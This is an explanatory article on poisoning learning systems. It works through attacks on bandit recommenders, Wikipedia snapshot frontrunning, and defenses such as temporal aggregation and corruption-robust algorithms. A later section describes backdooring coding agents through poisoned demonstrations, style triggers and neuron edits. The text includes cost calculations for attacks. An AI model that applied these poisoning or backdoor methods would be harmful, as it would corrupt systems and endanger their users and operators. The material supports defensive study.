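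Relying on older data also makes a system perform worse when nobody is poisoning it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy (a rule for choosing articles) on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two days without updating it. On the second day it achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained that day, and on the third day 46%. A news site that averaged over a month of data to resist poisoning would therefore recommend outdated articles.

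MSN dealt with this through the *learning rate*, which determines how far each new record moves the model. Most online learning algorithms lower this rate over time and become less sensitive to new data. MSN reset it every day so that the model could follow the news, and released new models throughout the day. A false click can therefore move the model further just after a reset than late in the day. The more sensitive period was probably short at MSN, because in a replay of one day's data the newly trained policy overtook the editors' ranking after 65,000 interactions, or about a minute of traffic. Complex would need almost two days to collect that many interactions.

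Complex kept its learning rate constant, so old records lose influence gradually. In the simplest case, a learning rate of η moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new record, and a record's weight after k more records is η(1 − η)^k. At η = 0.01, the weight halves every 69 records. If the news site estimated click rates this way, an attacker would need false clicks to make up about 4.3% of B's records to hold B's average at 10%. The same share is enough at any η, but the attack takes longer to work when η is smaller.

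The influence of old training data fades more gradually in neural networks. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports image-recognition experiments in which many participants each trained on their own data and the system combined the results in rounds. When the attackers stopped early, later honest rounds repaired the damage, though the poisoning could remain effective for another 30 to 50 rounds. Attacks late in training did more harm. Poisoned data is most dangerous when it arrives shortly before somebody saves or releases the model, provided enough rounds remain for it to take effect.

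### Edits timed to a snapshot

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of timing on Wikipedia in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Developers of language models usually train on *snapshots*, complete copies of the encyclopedia that Wikimedia publishes at intervals, rather than on the live site. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is present when a snapshot is made stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues used the term *frontrunning* for deliberately timing an edit so that the snapshot captures it before editors revert it.

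At the time, Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, in a documented order and at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, they found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these timings, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of articles in a snapshot. The median for other languages was higher, at 8.2% (ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%), mainly because smaller Wikipedias are faster to copy and the copying times are easier to predict.

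These figures are estimates from public records, because the researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons. Blocked addresses and limits on editing rates would probably have kept a real attacker well below 6.5%. But the poisoning attacks the researchers considered needed only about 0.01% of a dataset.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two remedies. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If copying took 24 hours and vandalism took an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect about 89.5% of articles. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold back each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy helps much with an edit that looks fine to a human moderator.

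Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. It has since changed the snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a planning document, lists guaranteed service levels as a benefit of moving to a new data pipeline. The Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* records the decision, in January 2026, to publish the new pipeline's files, mark the old ones as deprecated and reduce the schedule to once a month. This gives an attacker fewer chances to poison a snapshot, but a monthly snapshot can be as predictable as a fortnightly one, and developers use each one for longer. Dated copies are still a normal way to distribute Wikipedia. Wikimedia Enterprise, for example, offers a dataset that it captured in May 2026.

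The NSA's joint guidance warns of frontrunning by name, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*. In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) added advice to quarantine and test AI data before using it internally. A quarantine is much like Carlini and colleagues' waiting period, and the news site could add one by training each night on the clicks of the day before yesterday. MSN's 73% gives some idea of how much an extra day's delay might hurt a site like that.

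### Measuring an attack in days

The number of false records is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when thousands are easy to make. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore proposed measuring attacks in time. *Earliness* is the time from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection, and *duration* is the time from the first poisoned record to the last, both counted in days including the first and last day. If an attacker is active from 10 to 12 March and collection ends on 31 March, the earliness is 22 days and the duration is 3 days. A learner is robust to a duration of 3 days if no attack lasting 3 days or less can change its answer, however many records are poisoned.

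A defence called *temporal aggregation* trains a separate model on each period's data and takes a vote among the latest k models. Suppose that 24 monthly models vote 20 to 4 for a headline's correct category. An attacker who started within the last seven months can have affected at most seven models, and even if all seven switched from the correct category, it would still win 13 to 11. Training each model on several months of data weakens this protection, because a single poisoned month then affects several models.

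Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, updating the model every month. With 24 one-month models, they could guarantee the answer for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, but the baseline was only about 54%, on a task with 41 categories. The best amount of past data to train on varied a lot by subject. When they trained a single model on twelve months of headlines instead of one month, accuracy fell from 59% to 26% for world news and rose from 52% to 62% for travel.

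If the news site let its last seven nightly models vote on the favourite, the attacker would have to poison four of them, at 41 edits each. That makes 164 edits, fewer than the 281 that the seven-day average required, but the attacker would need access on four different nights, however many edits they made on each. Voting therefore protects better than averaging against a brief break-in, but worse against an insider with access over many nights.

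The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot choose the dates on their records. That assumption is realistic for an outsider who submits clicks, but a stored-data attacker can edit a January record in June. The old models are safe from such an edit as long as the operator keeps them and doesn't retrain them from the store. If the operator rebuilds old data or models, as Meta's daily job does with user histories, the store needs protection too. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of changes for this purpose.

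Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, object that the attacker in Wang and Feizi's model poisons the data all at once, without reacting to the learner. In their own model, each incoming record has a fixed chance of being the attacker's, and the attacker watches every update and uses it to choose the next false record. They derive an upper limit on the average long-run damage any such attacker can do, and use it to choose settings that give up some accuracy for robustness. So far they can compute the limit for estimating an average, with the fading weights described above, and for simple two-way classifiers.

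In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study how many updates an attacker can poison before a learner can no longer be defended, for learners that limit how far each update can move the model. If the attacker poisons a constant share of all updates and pushes the data in a consistent direction, no such learner can be guaranteed in general to settle on the right answer, even when each push is limited in size. The poisoned data can look exactly like a real change in the world. Three edits in every batch of the news site would be an attack of this kind, although the theory does not cover the simple averages the site uses.

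The outlook is better when the attacker poisons only a few updates, because a large poisoned change stands out. The operator still has to work out which update was poisoned, since the next honest update also produces a large change as the model moves back. Hu and Duan's test therefore compares two consecutive changes in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier, and rejects an update that fails. They prove that the model still converges if the number of poisoned updates is limited, however large the individual attacks are.

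## An attacker who can edit the stored data

An attacker who can edit the stored data needs 41 false clicks on B to make it the news site's favourite. Lowering A's click rate, currently 900 clicks in 9,000 showings, below B's 6% would take 361 edits, because A has nine times as many records as B and each edit moves its average one-ninth as far.

An intruder who can also add or delete records has other ways to get the same result:

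| What the attacker does | Records affected |
|---|---|
| Turns B's non-clicks into clicks | 41 |
| Adds new clicks on B | 45 |
| Turns A's clicks into non-clicks | 361 |
| Deletes A's clicks | 383 |
| Deletes B's non-clicks | 401 |
| Adds showings of A without a click | 6,001 |

Permission to delete is less useful to an attacker than permission to write, but it can still do harm. Someone who controls a job that removes records for privacy reasons could make B the favourite by deleting 383 records, and every remaining record would be genuine.

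### The smallest edit as a calculation

With two articles and a log of clicks, simple arithmetic is enough. Liu and Shroff give a general version for epsilon-greedy, which covers any number of arms and rewards of any size:

> minimise the sum of the squared changes to the rewards
> subject to: the target's new average ≥ every other arm's new average + ξ

The small margin ξ prevents a tie. This is a *quadratic program*, meaning that the quantity to minimise is quadratic (here a sum of squares) and the conditions are linear. The conditions are linear because an average is linear in the rewards. Adding 1 to one of B's 1,000 rewards raises B's average by 0.001, whatever the other rewards are.

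Quadratic programs of this kind are easy to solve because a sum of squares is shaped like a bowl, and linear conditions don't create false minima where a solver could get stuck. Standard software therefore finds the best attack even for a large log. Liu and Shroff prove that a solution always exists, since the attacker can lower the rewards of all the other arms until each one's average falls below the target's.

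For two articles the solution fits in a few lines. Let g be the gap the attacker has to close (0.04, ignoring the margin), and let mA and mB be the numbers of records. Squaring penalises large changes, so the cheapest way to move an average is to change all its rewards equally. Raising B's average by b then costs mB × b², and lowering A's by a costs mA × a², where a and b must add up to g. The total is smallest when mA × a = mB × b, which gives

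> b = g × mA/(mA + mB) = 0.036
> a = g × mB/(mA + mB) = 0.004
> least squared change = g² × mA mB/(mA + mB) = 0.0016 × 900 = 1.44

Researchers use a *poisoning effort ratio* to compare attacks on different data. It divides the square root of the squared change by the square root of the sum of the squared original rewards. Here the ratio is √1.44/√960, or about 4%.

This solution adds 0.036 to each of B's rewards and subtracts 0.004 from each of A's. It therefore changes all 10,000 records, and it can't be applied to a click log, which records only whole clicks. The 41 edits that do work have a squared change of 41 and an effort ratio of 21%, although they affect only 0.4% of the records. The squared measure suits rewards that can take any value, such as revenue or viewing time, but for clicks an operator should count edits.

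The formula is still useful for estimating exposure, because mA mB/(mA + mB) is always less than the smaller of the two counts. How much an attacker must change therefore depends mainly on the article with fewer records, however large the log is. If the site showed B only ten times a day, one or two false clicks would usually be enough. Exploration loses the site 40 clicks a day, but it also makes B's average harder to falsify.

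### UCB and Thompson sampling

The same method works against UCB, with scores in place of averages. UCB's bonus depends only on how often it has picked each arm. An attacker who edits only rewards doesn't change those counts, so the conditions stay linear.

*Thompson sampling* explores by drawing a random number for each arm from a bell curve centred on the arm's average, then picking the arm with the highest draw. The curve narrows as records accumulate. An attacker can make the target likely to win but not certain, and the exact probability is awkward to calculate. Liu and Shroff instead add up each rival's chance of beating the target and require the total to stay below a limit. This is stricter than necessary, so their attack may change the data more than it needs to, but the optimization problem still has a single minimum and remains easy to solve.

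In simulations of all three attacks, each trial had five arms and ran for 1,000 rounds before the attacker edited the log. The target arm had an average reward of 0, and the other four had averages drawn at random between 0 and 1. All the attacks succeeded in 1,000 trials, with effort ratios below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

The set-up helps explain why the ratios are so low. The simulated epsilon-greedy algorithm used ε = 1/t, which produces only about 7.5 random picks in 1,000 rounds, shared among five arms. The target was the worst arm, so it would often have had just a few records to falsify. Attacking UCB probably requires only small changes to the data because each pick shrinks the leading arm's bonus, which keeps the scores close together.

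An attack succeeded in these trials if the algorithm's next choice was the one the attacker wanted. On a site that updates its rule once a day, that success would last for a whole day of choices. An algorithm that updates after every click could start to recover almost immediately.

### Aiming at one kind of visitor

Most recommenders tailor their suggestions to the visitor, so an attacker can choose whom to mislead. Ma and colleagues give the example of an attacker pushing a particular article to readers from certain political bases.

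The attack targets the *linear contextual bandit*, which describes each visitor by a list of numbers, x, and predicts each article's reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, with separate weights for each article. The algorithm estimates the weights from past records by *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that discourages large weights, then adds a bonus for uncertainty as UCB does. The attacker picks a visitor profile x\* and a target article, then makes the smallest squared change to the recorded rewards that makes the target's score for x\* exceed every other article's by a set margin.

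This is also a quadratic program, because ridge regression is linear in the rewards. An article's predicted reward for x\* is

> w(1) r(1) + w(2) r(2) + … over all the article's records

where r(i) is the reward in record i and w(i) is that record's influence on the prediction. The influence depends on who the visitors were and on the regression's settings, but not on the rewards, so it stays fixed during the attack. With a single competitor and a gap of g between the two scores, the least squared change is

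> g² / (the sum of w(i)² over both articles' records)

For plain averages, every influence is 1/mA or 1/mB, and this formula gives the same 1.44 as before.

The most efficient edits change the records with the most influence. Ma and colleagues' attacker raised the target arm's rewards for past visitors who resembled x\* and lowered them for very different ones, and did the reverse for the leading competitors. In one trial, the five arms had scores of 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818. The attack raised the target, the second arm, to 0.605 and lowered the third and fifth to 0.604. It left the first and fourth alone because they were already below 0.604.

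The attack succeeded in all 100 of the paper's synthetic trials, which used five arms, 1,000 records and profiles of ten numbers. The median effort ratio, which compares the size of the changes with the size of the rewards, was 0.26. The paper interprets this as having to manipulate about 26% of the rewards, but the ratio doesn't measure how many records were changed.

Ma and colleagues did count the changed records in their test on real data. They used clicks on Yahoo's front page from a morning in May 2009 when the same 20 articles were available throughout. The algorithm trained on 8,000 visits, and they used 163,667 other visits for testing. They chose a common visitor profile, a less common one and one that appeared only once in the test data, and for each they promoted the article with the lowest score. Finding the fewest whole clicks to change is a hard combinatorial problem, so they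 allowed fractional clicks and rounded the result, which means that fewer edits might have been enough.

| Target profile (test visits) | Rewards changed, of 8,000 | Effort ratio | Test visits with a different recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (5,508) | 82 (1.0%) | 0.572 | 53.9% |
| Less common (106) | 9 (0.1%) | 0.189 | 7.5% |
| Rare (1) | 19 (0.2%) | 0.275 | 50.4% |

Every edit turned a non-click into a click on the promoted article. The effort ratios imply that the 8,000 records contained only about 250 clicks, so changing 1% of the records would have increased total clicks by about a third. All 82 false clicks went to one article, when the average article had about 12 clicks. An operator would probably have noticed them just by counting clicks per article, but could much more easily have mistaken nine extra clicks for an ordinary rise in the article's popularity.

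### When no edit is enough

Ma and colleagues also worked out exactly when their attack is impossible. The attacker fails for a profile x\* if some competing article satisfies two conditions:

> (i) no past record of the target or of this competitor has any influence on the prediction for x\*
> (ii) the target's uncertainty bonus for x\* is smaller than the competitor's plus the margin

Suppose the news site describes visitors only by country, with a separate number for each, and has never shown A or B to anyone in Norway. The predicted reward for a Norwegian is then 0 for both articles, and editing other people's clicks won't change it. The site therefore chooses between the articles by their bonuses alone, which the attacker can't change by editing rewards.

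This protects very few systems, because condition (i) requires a complete lack of relevant data about both articles, and a deployed learner collects more data every day. Ma and colleagues expect that an attacker could target practically any profile given a typical amount of history. More data can make an attack take more effort, but it also makes condition (i) less likely to hold.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can edit every stored reward and set it to any value. In a real system, limits on which rewards the attacker can edit, or on the values they can set, can stop an attack that the theorem allows. For example, the 30-day window stops such an attack when an intruder can edit only the last day's rewards.

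### Changes for other visitors

An edit aimed at one profile also changes the predictions for other profiles, because all profiles share the same weights. Ma and colleagues call the share of visitors whose recommended article changes the *side-effect fraction*. In the Yahoo test, the 19 edits aimed at a profile that appeared once changed the recommended article on about 82,000 test visits.

This would help an attacker who wants the article to reach everybody, but it also gives the operator something to look for. The operator can run the old and new models on a random sample of visitor profiles and count how many recommendations differ. With 10,000 profiles, the sampling error in the percentage that differ would seldom exceed one percentage point. The operator also needs to know how many recommendations change in an ordinary update, which could be a lot on a news site.

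The side effects can be small. In synthetic tests with profiles of two numbers, the median side effect was between 22% and 32%, and it did not grow with the number of arms. With five arms, the median fell from 43.5% to 9.0% and then 3.5% as the profiles became longer. A record with a longer profile has less in common with most other visitors, so an attacker can aim more precisely. The Yahoo profiles had only six numbers. Current recommenders use far more information about each person, but most are not linear, so the synthetic figures can't be used to predict their side effects.

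The Yahoo test has only three cases, and the attack promoted the same article in both cases with large side effects. The difference in side effects may therefore come from the article as much as from how common the target profile was.

### Limited knowledge and valid rewards

Both papers assume the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm. For plain averages, the attacker needs to know less. Liu and Shroff's attack on epsilon-greedy doesn't require the value of ε, and an attacker unsure of A's exact click rate could aim for 12% to be safe, which takes 60 edits instead of 41. In the contextual case, the attacker needs the visitor features and the regression settings to calculate each record's influence. Neither paper tests how well the attack works when the attacker has to guess them.

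The assumption that rewards can take any value matters more when the attacker wants the effect to last. Suppose the news site starts with this day's log and adds every later record to it. The 41 false clicks make B the favourite for a day, but the genuine click data from that day lowers B's average to 6.4%, and A becomes the favourite at the next update.

To keep B in front for a week, the attacker does better to turn 601 of A's clicks into non-clicks. A's average drops to 3.3% and recovers slowly, because the site now shows A only 1,000 times a day. This works only because readers sometimes click on B. If nobody ever clicked on B, A would overtake it after one day of honest clicks even if the attacker had erased all 900 of A's clicks, since a click reward can't go below 0. The attacker would also have to add false clicks to B.

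Zeng and colleagues analyse this situation for UCB in *Beyond Reward Suppression*. Their attacker can only add valid records to the log before launch. It knows the algorithm and how long it will run, but not the true average rewards. Its aim is much more ambitious than in the earlier papers, because the algorithm must choose the target every time after launch.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the target's true average is close to 0. The attacker has to keep the target's recorded average at some level ρ above 0 for all T rounds, while genuine low rewards keep pulling it down. They also need enough fake zeros on each of the K − 1 competitors to shrink its bonus below ρ. The number of fake records is roughly

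> T × ρ for promoting the target
> 9σ² (K − 1) ln T / ρ² for suppressing the competitors

With a higher ρ, promotion takes more records and suppression takes fewer. The total is lowest when promotion takes twice as many records as suppression, and it then grows in proportion to T^(2/3) × (K ln T)^(1/3). Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can use substantially fewer records, and that any attack close to the minimum must use about two-thirds of its records on the target. For a target whose true average is well above 0, the total grows only with K ln T, which is far smaller.

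They tested this on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, counting four stars or more as a reward of 1. The target was *Glitter*, which received four stars or more in only 11 of its 669 ratings. After the attack, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every repetition. With another method, which only lowers the other films' ratings and keeps them within valid values, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the one million rounds.

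The attack is less alarming in absolute numbers. With ten films and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records. The genuine log in these tests had five ratings per film, so the fakes would outnumber the real ratings by more than 2,000 to one. The attack assumes that the learner treats every record as genuine. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave filtering and larger genuine logs to future work. The result is therefore most relevant to a new system with few records and no check on where they came from.

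### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

A company that adapts a coding agent to its own needs may start with a dataset and a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that someone else produced. Anyone who can edit these files before the company uses them is in much the same position as the intruder in the news site's data store. In the attacks that Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned of in November 2026, the agent runs the attacker's code, so the possible damage is much greater than a day of badly chosen articles on a news site.

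A neural network's output isn't linear in its training data, so a quadratic program can't find the attack that changes the data least. Researchers instead have to poison models and measure the effects. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations (examples of how an agent should carry out a task) made agents leak confidential user information with over 80% success. Four guardrail models and a defence that inspects the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) failed to detect or prevent the leaks.

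These attacks can also have much smaller side effects than the Yahoo attack, because the attacker can tie the bad behaviour to a trigger. *Poison with Style* uses a particular Python coding style as the trigger. When the existing code had that style, the poisoned models completed it with a common security flaw, a failure to check input properly, 95% of the time. Their scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than 5%. Comparing the old and new models on ordinary tasks could have exposed the attack on Yahoo's common profile, but it would reveal very little here.

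The main obstacle to detection, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), is that a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A malware scan of the file wouldn't find the backdoor, because it is a learned response and not a malicious program. Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, so more training isn't a reliable fix either.

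An attacker with write access to the checkpoint doesn't need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes giving a capable agent a hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. It also found that frontier AI agents can detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights. These edits may be easier to find than a backdoor learned from poisoned examples, since training usually changes many weights.

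## An attacker who can alter feedback on its way to the learner

An attacker who alters feedback in transit has to decide what to do with each record as it passes, while an intruder in the data store can count a whole day's clicks before changing any of them. In the model of Jun and colleagues, the in-transit attacker doesn't know the arms' true average rewards. The attacker wants the learner to pick a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while changing the rewards as little as possible in total.

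The attacker can continue for as long as they have access, and the attack gets cheaper once it starts to work.

### Why success lowers the cost

Suppose the attacker keeps access to the news site's pipeline for a month, and the site still trains each night on the latest day's clicks. On the first day the site shows B only 1,000 times, so adding clicks to B takes the fewest changes. From the second day the site shows B more often than A, so A becomes the article with few records.

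| | Clicks to add to B | Clicks to erase from A |
|---|---|---|
| First day (A is the favourite) | 41 | 361 |
| Each later day (B is the favourite) | 361 | 41 |

These numbers are for an average day, and an attacker who can't see the day's totals in advance would make a few more changes. Over 30 days, adding clicks to B on the first day and erasing A's clicks afterwards takes about 1,230 changes, compared with about 10,500 for adding clicks to B throughout.

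Jun and colleagues' attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms and never changes the target arm's. If the attack succeeds, the learner picks the target in nearly every round, so raising the target's reward would mean altering feedback in nearly every round.

The news site explores at a constant rate, so it shows A 1,000 times a day indefinitely and the attacker has to keep erasing clicks. Most algorithms in the theory explore less and less, and then the cost grows much more slowly. To see why, suppose the attacker erases every click on A from the start. In the data that reach the learner, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.06. B really is the best arm in those data, and each showing of A adds 0.06 to the regret. A learner that keeps its expected regret below R will therefore show A at most R/0.06 times on average, and only one showing in ten brings a click to erase:

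> expected attack cost ≤ 0.1 × R/0.06 ≈ 1.7 R

Good bandit algorithms keep R roughly proportional to ln T, where T is the number of rounds, so the amount of feedback the attacker must alter is also roughly proportional to ln T. Going from 100,000 visits to 10 million raises ln T from 11.5 to 16.1, so the attacker must alter about 40% more feedback, while the clicks the site loses by showing B grow a hundredfold, from about 4,000 to about 400,000. The learner's efficiency helps the attacker, because a learner that quickly stops choosing bad options also quickly stops choosing an option that the attacker has made look bad.

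An attacker who knew the true averages could subtract slightly more than the gap each time. Jun and colleagues show how to do nearly as well without knowing them. The attacker tracks the target's average and, whenever the learner picks another arm, makes the smallest deduction that leaves that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin allows for chance variation in the target's rewards so far, and shrinks as the learner receives more of them.

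In a test over 10,000 rounds, an epsilon-greedy learner with two arms and an exploration probability of 1/t picked the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack.

### The bound for UCB

Against UCB, the attacker keeps each other arm's average at least Δ₀ below the target's, in addition to the safety margin. UCB can still pick such an arm, because an arm with few records gets a large bonus for uncertainty. If the learner has picked the arm n times so far, the bonus can make up for the deficit in round t only if

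> 3σ √(ln t / n) > Δ₀, which means n < 9σ² ln t / Δ₀²

Once n passes this limit, the learner leaves the arm alone until ln t has grown enough. Jun and colleagues' full result is that, with high probability, the learner picks each non-target arm at most

> 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) ln T times

With two arms, a margin Δ₀ equal to the noise level σ, and T = 100,000, this is 2 + 9 × 11.51, or about 106. The attacker alters rewards only in those rounds, so they need to change at most about 106 rewards, or 0.1% of the total. In all the other rounds, the learner picks the target and receives its unaltered reward.

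A wider margin reduces the number of changes to the feedback but makes each one larger. In a simulation of ten million rounds, UCB picked the better arm only twice under attack. The attack starts only after the learner has tried each arm once, so the attacker lowered the reward just once, by a large amount.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) explains why one deduction per rival arm can be enough. If the attacker knows T in advance, they can lower each rival's first average by slightly more than 3σ√(ln T), and the rival's bonus will then never be large enough for UCB to try it again. The total deduction grows only with √(ln T). A much expanded version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, keeps the total about the same when T is unknown by making the deficit grow exponentially with the number of times the learner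 has picked the rival. It also covers Thompson sampling, and proves that no attack on either algorithm can succeed with a much smaller total.

Epsilon-greedy is harder to attack than UCB, and Zuo proves that the attacker's total change to the rewards must grow at least as fast as ln T. Epsilon-greedy keeps picking arms other than the attacker's target at random, however bad their averages look, and the attacker must reduce each new genuine reward from them. UCB explores more intelligently, but an attacker can almost completely stop it from exploring an arm.

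These attacks can succeed with so few changes only if rewards can take any value, an assumption that Jun and colleagues acknowledge. For clicks, with σ = 1/2 and T = 100,000, Zuo's single deduction would have to exceed 5.1, but an attacker can remove at most one click. Erasing all of A's clicks puts its average only 0.06 below B's. Under the UCB bound with Δ₀ = 0.06, A is shown at most about 7,200 times, and about 720 of those showings would have a click to erase. Rejecting impossible rewards therefore raises the number of changes needed from one to several hundred, which is still less than 1% of the records.

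### Attacking an unknown algorithm

Keeping the algorithm secret doesn't help much either. Liu and Shroff designed an attack that needs no information about it. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts

> the arm's true average so far − the target's true average so far + an allowance for error in both

or nothing if this is negative. The attacker can calculate both averages because they see each reward before altering it. The allowance for an arm with n records is

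> √((2σ²/n) × ln(π²Kn²/(3δ)))

where K is the number of arms and δ is the probability that any of the estimates is ever off by more than its allowance. With the news site's log and δ = 5%, the allowance is 0.036 for A and 0.097 for B. The attacker would therefore subtract about 0.17 to close a gap of 0.04. Subtracting too much wastes effort but can't make the attack fail, whereas subtracting too little can. The waste shrinks as more records come in.

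Liu and Shroff's theorem covers any learner whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than log T with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the attack makes such a learner pick the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the total change the attacker makes to the feedback also grows no faster than log T.

In 100 two-armed trials of 100,000 rounds each, the attack worked against epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. It had to alter the feedback slightly more than Jun and colleagues' tailored attacks did against epsilon-greedy, and much more against UCB, which returns to the rejected arm more often than the other two algorithms do.

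The theorem supports a narrower claim than Liu and Shroff's conclusion that no robust bandit algorithm can be immune to this attack. Regret guarantees usually assume that each arm's average reward stays fixed, but here the deductions shrink over time, so a learner's guarantee may not carry over to the altered rewards. The attacker must also be free to subtract any amount, but on a click log, erasing every click on A lowers its average by only 0.10, not 0.17. The theorem also doesn't cover learners that accept more than logarithmic regret, and accepting more regret is one way to build a defence.

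### Learners built to tolerate corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, approached the problem from the learner's side. In one of their examples, a program repeatedly runs searches that bring up a certain advertisement but never clicks on it, to make a competitor's advertisement look better. They measure the attack by a *corruption budget* C, which limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner picks that arm. They aim for an algorithm that works without being given C and whose regret rises gradually as C grows.

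Standard algorithms lack this property because they base most of their decisions on a few early records. One of them, *active arm elimination*, permanently drops an arm once it looks clearly worse than another, so an attacker who corrupts the first few rounds can get the best arm dropped.

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this algorithm side by side and send each visit to one of them at random. If there are 100 false rewards in total, a copy that gets one visit in 100 receives about one of them. The copies with many visits learn quickly but are easily misled by false rewards, so when a slower, more reliable copy eliminates an arm, the faster copies eliminate it too.

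Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, obtained a better guarantee with a simpler method. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in periods, each up to about four times as long as the last. In each period it tries every arm, the worse-looking ones less often, and it uses only data from the previous period. It never drops an arm, so a mistake caused by false rewards doesn't become permanent.

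For two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, the regret bounds are, leaving out constants and logarithms,

> Lykouris and colleagues: (2C + 1)/Δ
> Gupta and colleagues: 2C + 1/Δ

The difference matters when Δ is small. With the news site's gap of 0.04 and C = 100, the corruption adds 5,000 to the first bound and 200 to the second. The site could lose at most 4,000 clicks in 100,000 visits, so the first bound would not be useful here. Neither method can avoid some dependence on C. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner with logarithmic regret without an attack must, in the worst case, lose an amount roughly proportional to C.

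The constants in BARBAR's published settings also slow learning in practice, because they multiply the length of every period by roughly 9,000 for a site with two articles and a 5% chance of failure. With 10,000 visits a day, the news site would show A and B equally often for more than a year before it began to favour A, losing 200 clicks a day instead of 40. An engineer would choose a smaller constant, but the proof relies on the large one, so the guarantee would no longer hold as stated.

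Researchers have extended these methods to many other kinds of bandit. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends them to learners that show a ranked list of items instead of a single item.

### Acting before or after the choice

Jun and colleagues showed that a tiny amount of tampering can take over a learner, while Lykouris and colleagues, publishing in the same year, presented a learner that withstands moderate tampering. The results differ mainly because the two kinds of attacker act at different moments.

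In the work of Lykouris and of Gupta, the attacker knows how likely the learner is to pick each arm, but must set the altered rewards for all the arms before the learner picks one. Suppose such an attacker wants to erase every click on A, on a day when the site shows A on 1,000 of 10,000 visits. The attacker doesn't know which visits those will be, so they must prepare for all 10,000 and use part of the budget on each of the 1,000 visitors who would click on A if they saw it. An attacker who acts after the choice only has to erase the 100 clicks that occur when A is actually shown.

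The difference grows as the learner shows A less often. Over 100,000 rounds, an attacker who sees UCB's choices needs at most about 106 changes. If the choices were random and the attacker had to prepare a change for every round, the budget needed would be proportional to the number of rounds. The robust algorithms' guarantees allow very large losses at a budget of that size, so the two sets of results are consistent.

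The defence works only if the learner chooses at random. Plain UCB makes no random choices, so an attacker who knows the algorithm and its data can predict the next arm and attack just as effectively when acting first.

An operator who is worried about intruders in the pipeline should assume that they see the choice, because anyone at the join has the article and the click in front of them. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, argue that this is also more realistic for malicious users, who see a recommendation before they respond to it. Their algorithm defends against such an attacker with a simple change to Thompson sampling. It adds

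> C̄ / (n + 1)

to the average of an arm with n records, where C̄ is the largest total change to the rewards that the operator expects. This is about the most that the attacker could have lowered the average. If C̄ is 106, an arm with 1,000 records gets an extra 0.106 and one with 10,000 records gets an extra 0.011. The learner therefore gives every arm the benefit of the doubt until it has enough records to make tampering on that scale unimportant.

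If the true total C is no larger than C̄, the expected regret is at most of the order of

> √(K T ln K) + K C̄

An operator who does not know C can set C̄ to √(T ln K / K), which is 186 for two arms and 100,000 rounds. In principle this covers the 106 changes of up to one click each that might be enough against UCB, though the guarantee leaves out a constant factor. Regret then grows with √T instead of ln T. If the attacker changes more than C̄, the theorem gives no guarantee.

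Xu and colleagues also have a version for contextual bandits. It gives less weight to records whose context would let a false reward move the estimate furthest, which are the records an attacker would choose.

### The limits of a robust learner

Some bandit algorithms, called *adversarial bandit* algorithms, do not assume that rewards follow a stable pattern. The best known, Exp3, picks arms at random with changing probabilities and keeps its regret to about √T over T rounds for any sequence of rewards, even one that an opponent chose in advance. This guarantee may not fully protect the learner from an attacker who alters its feedback.

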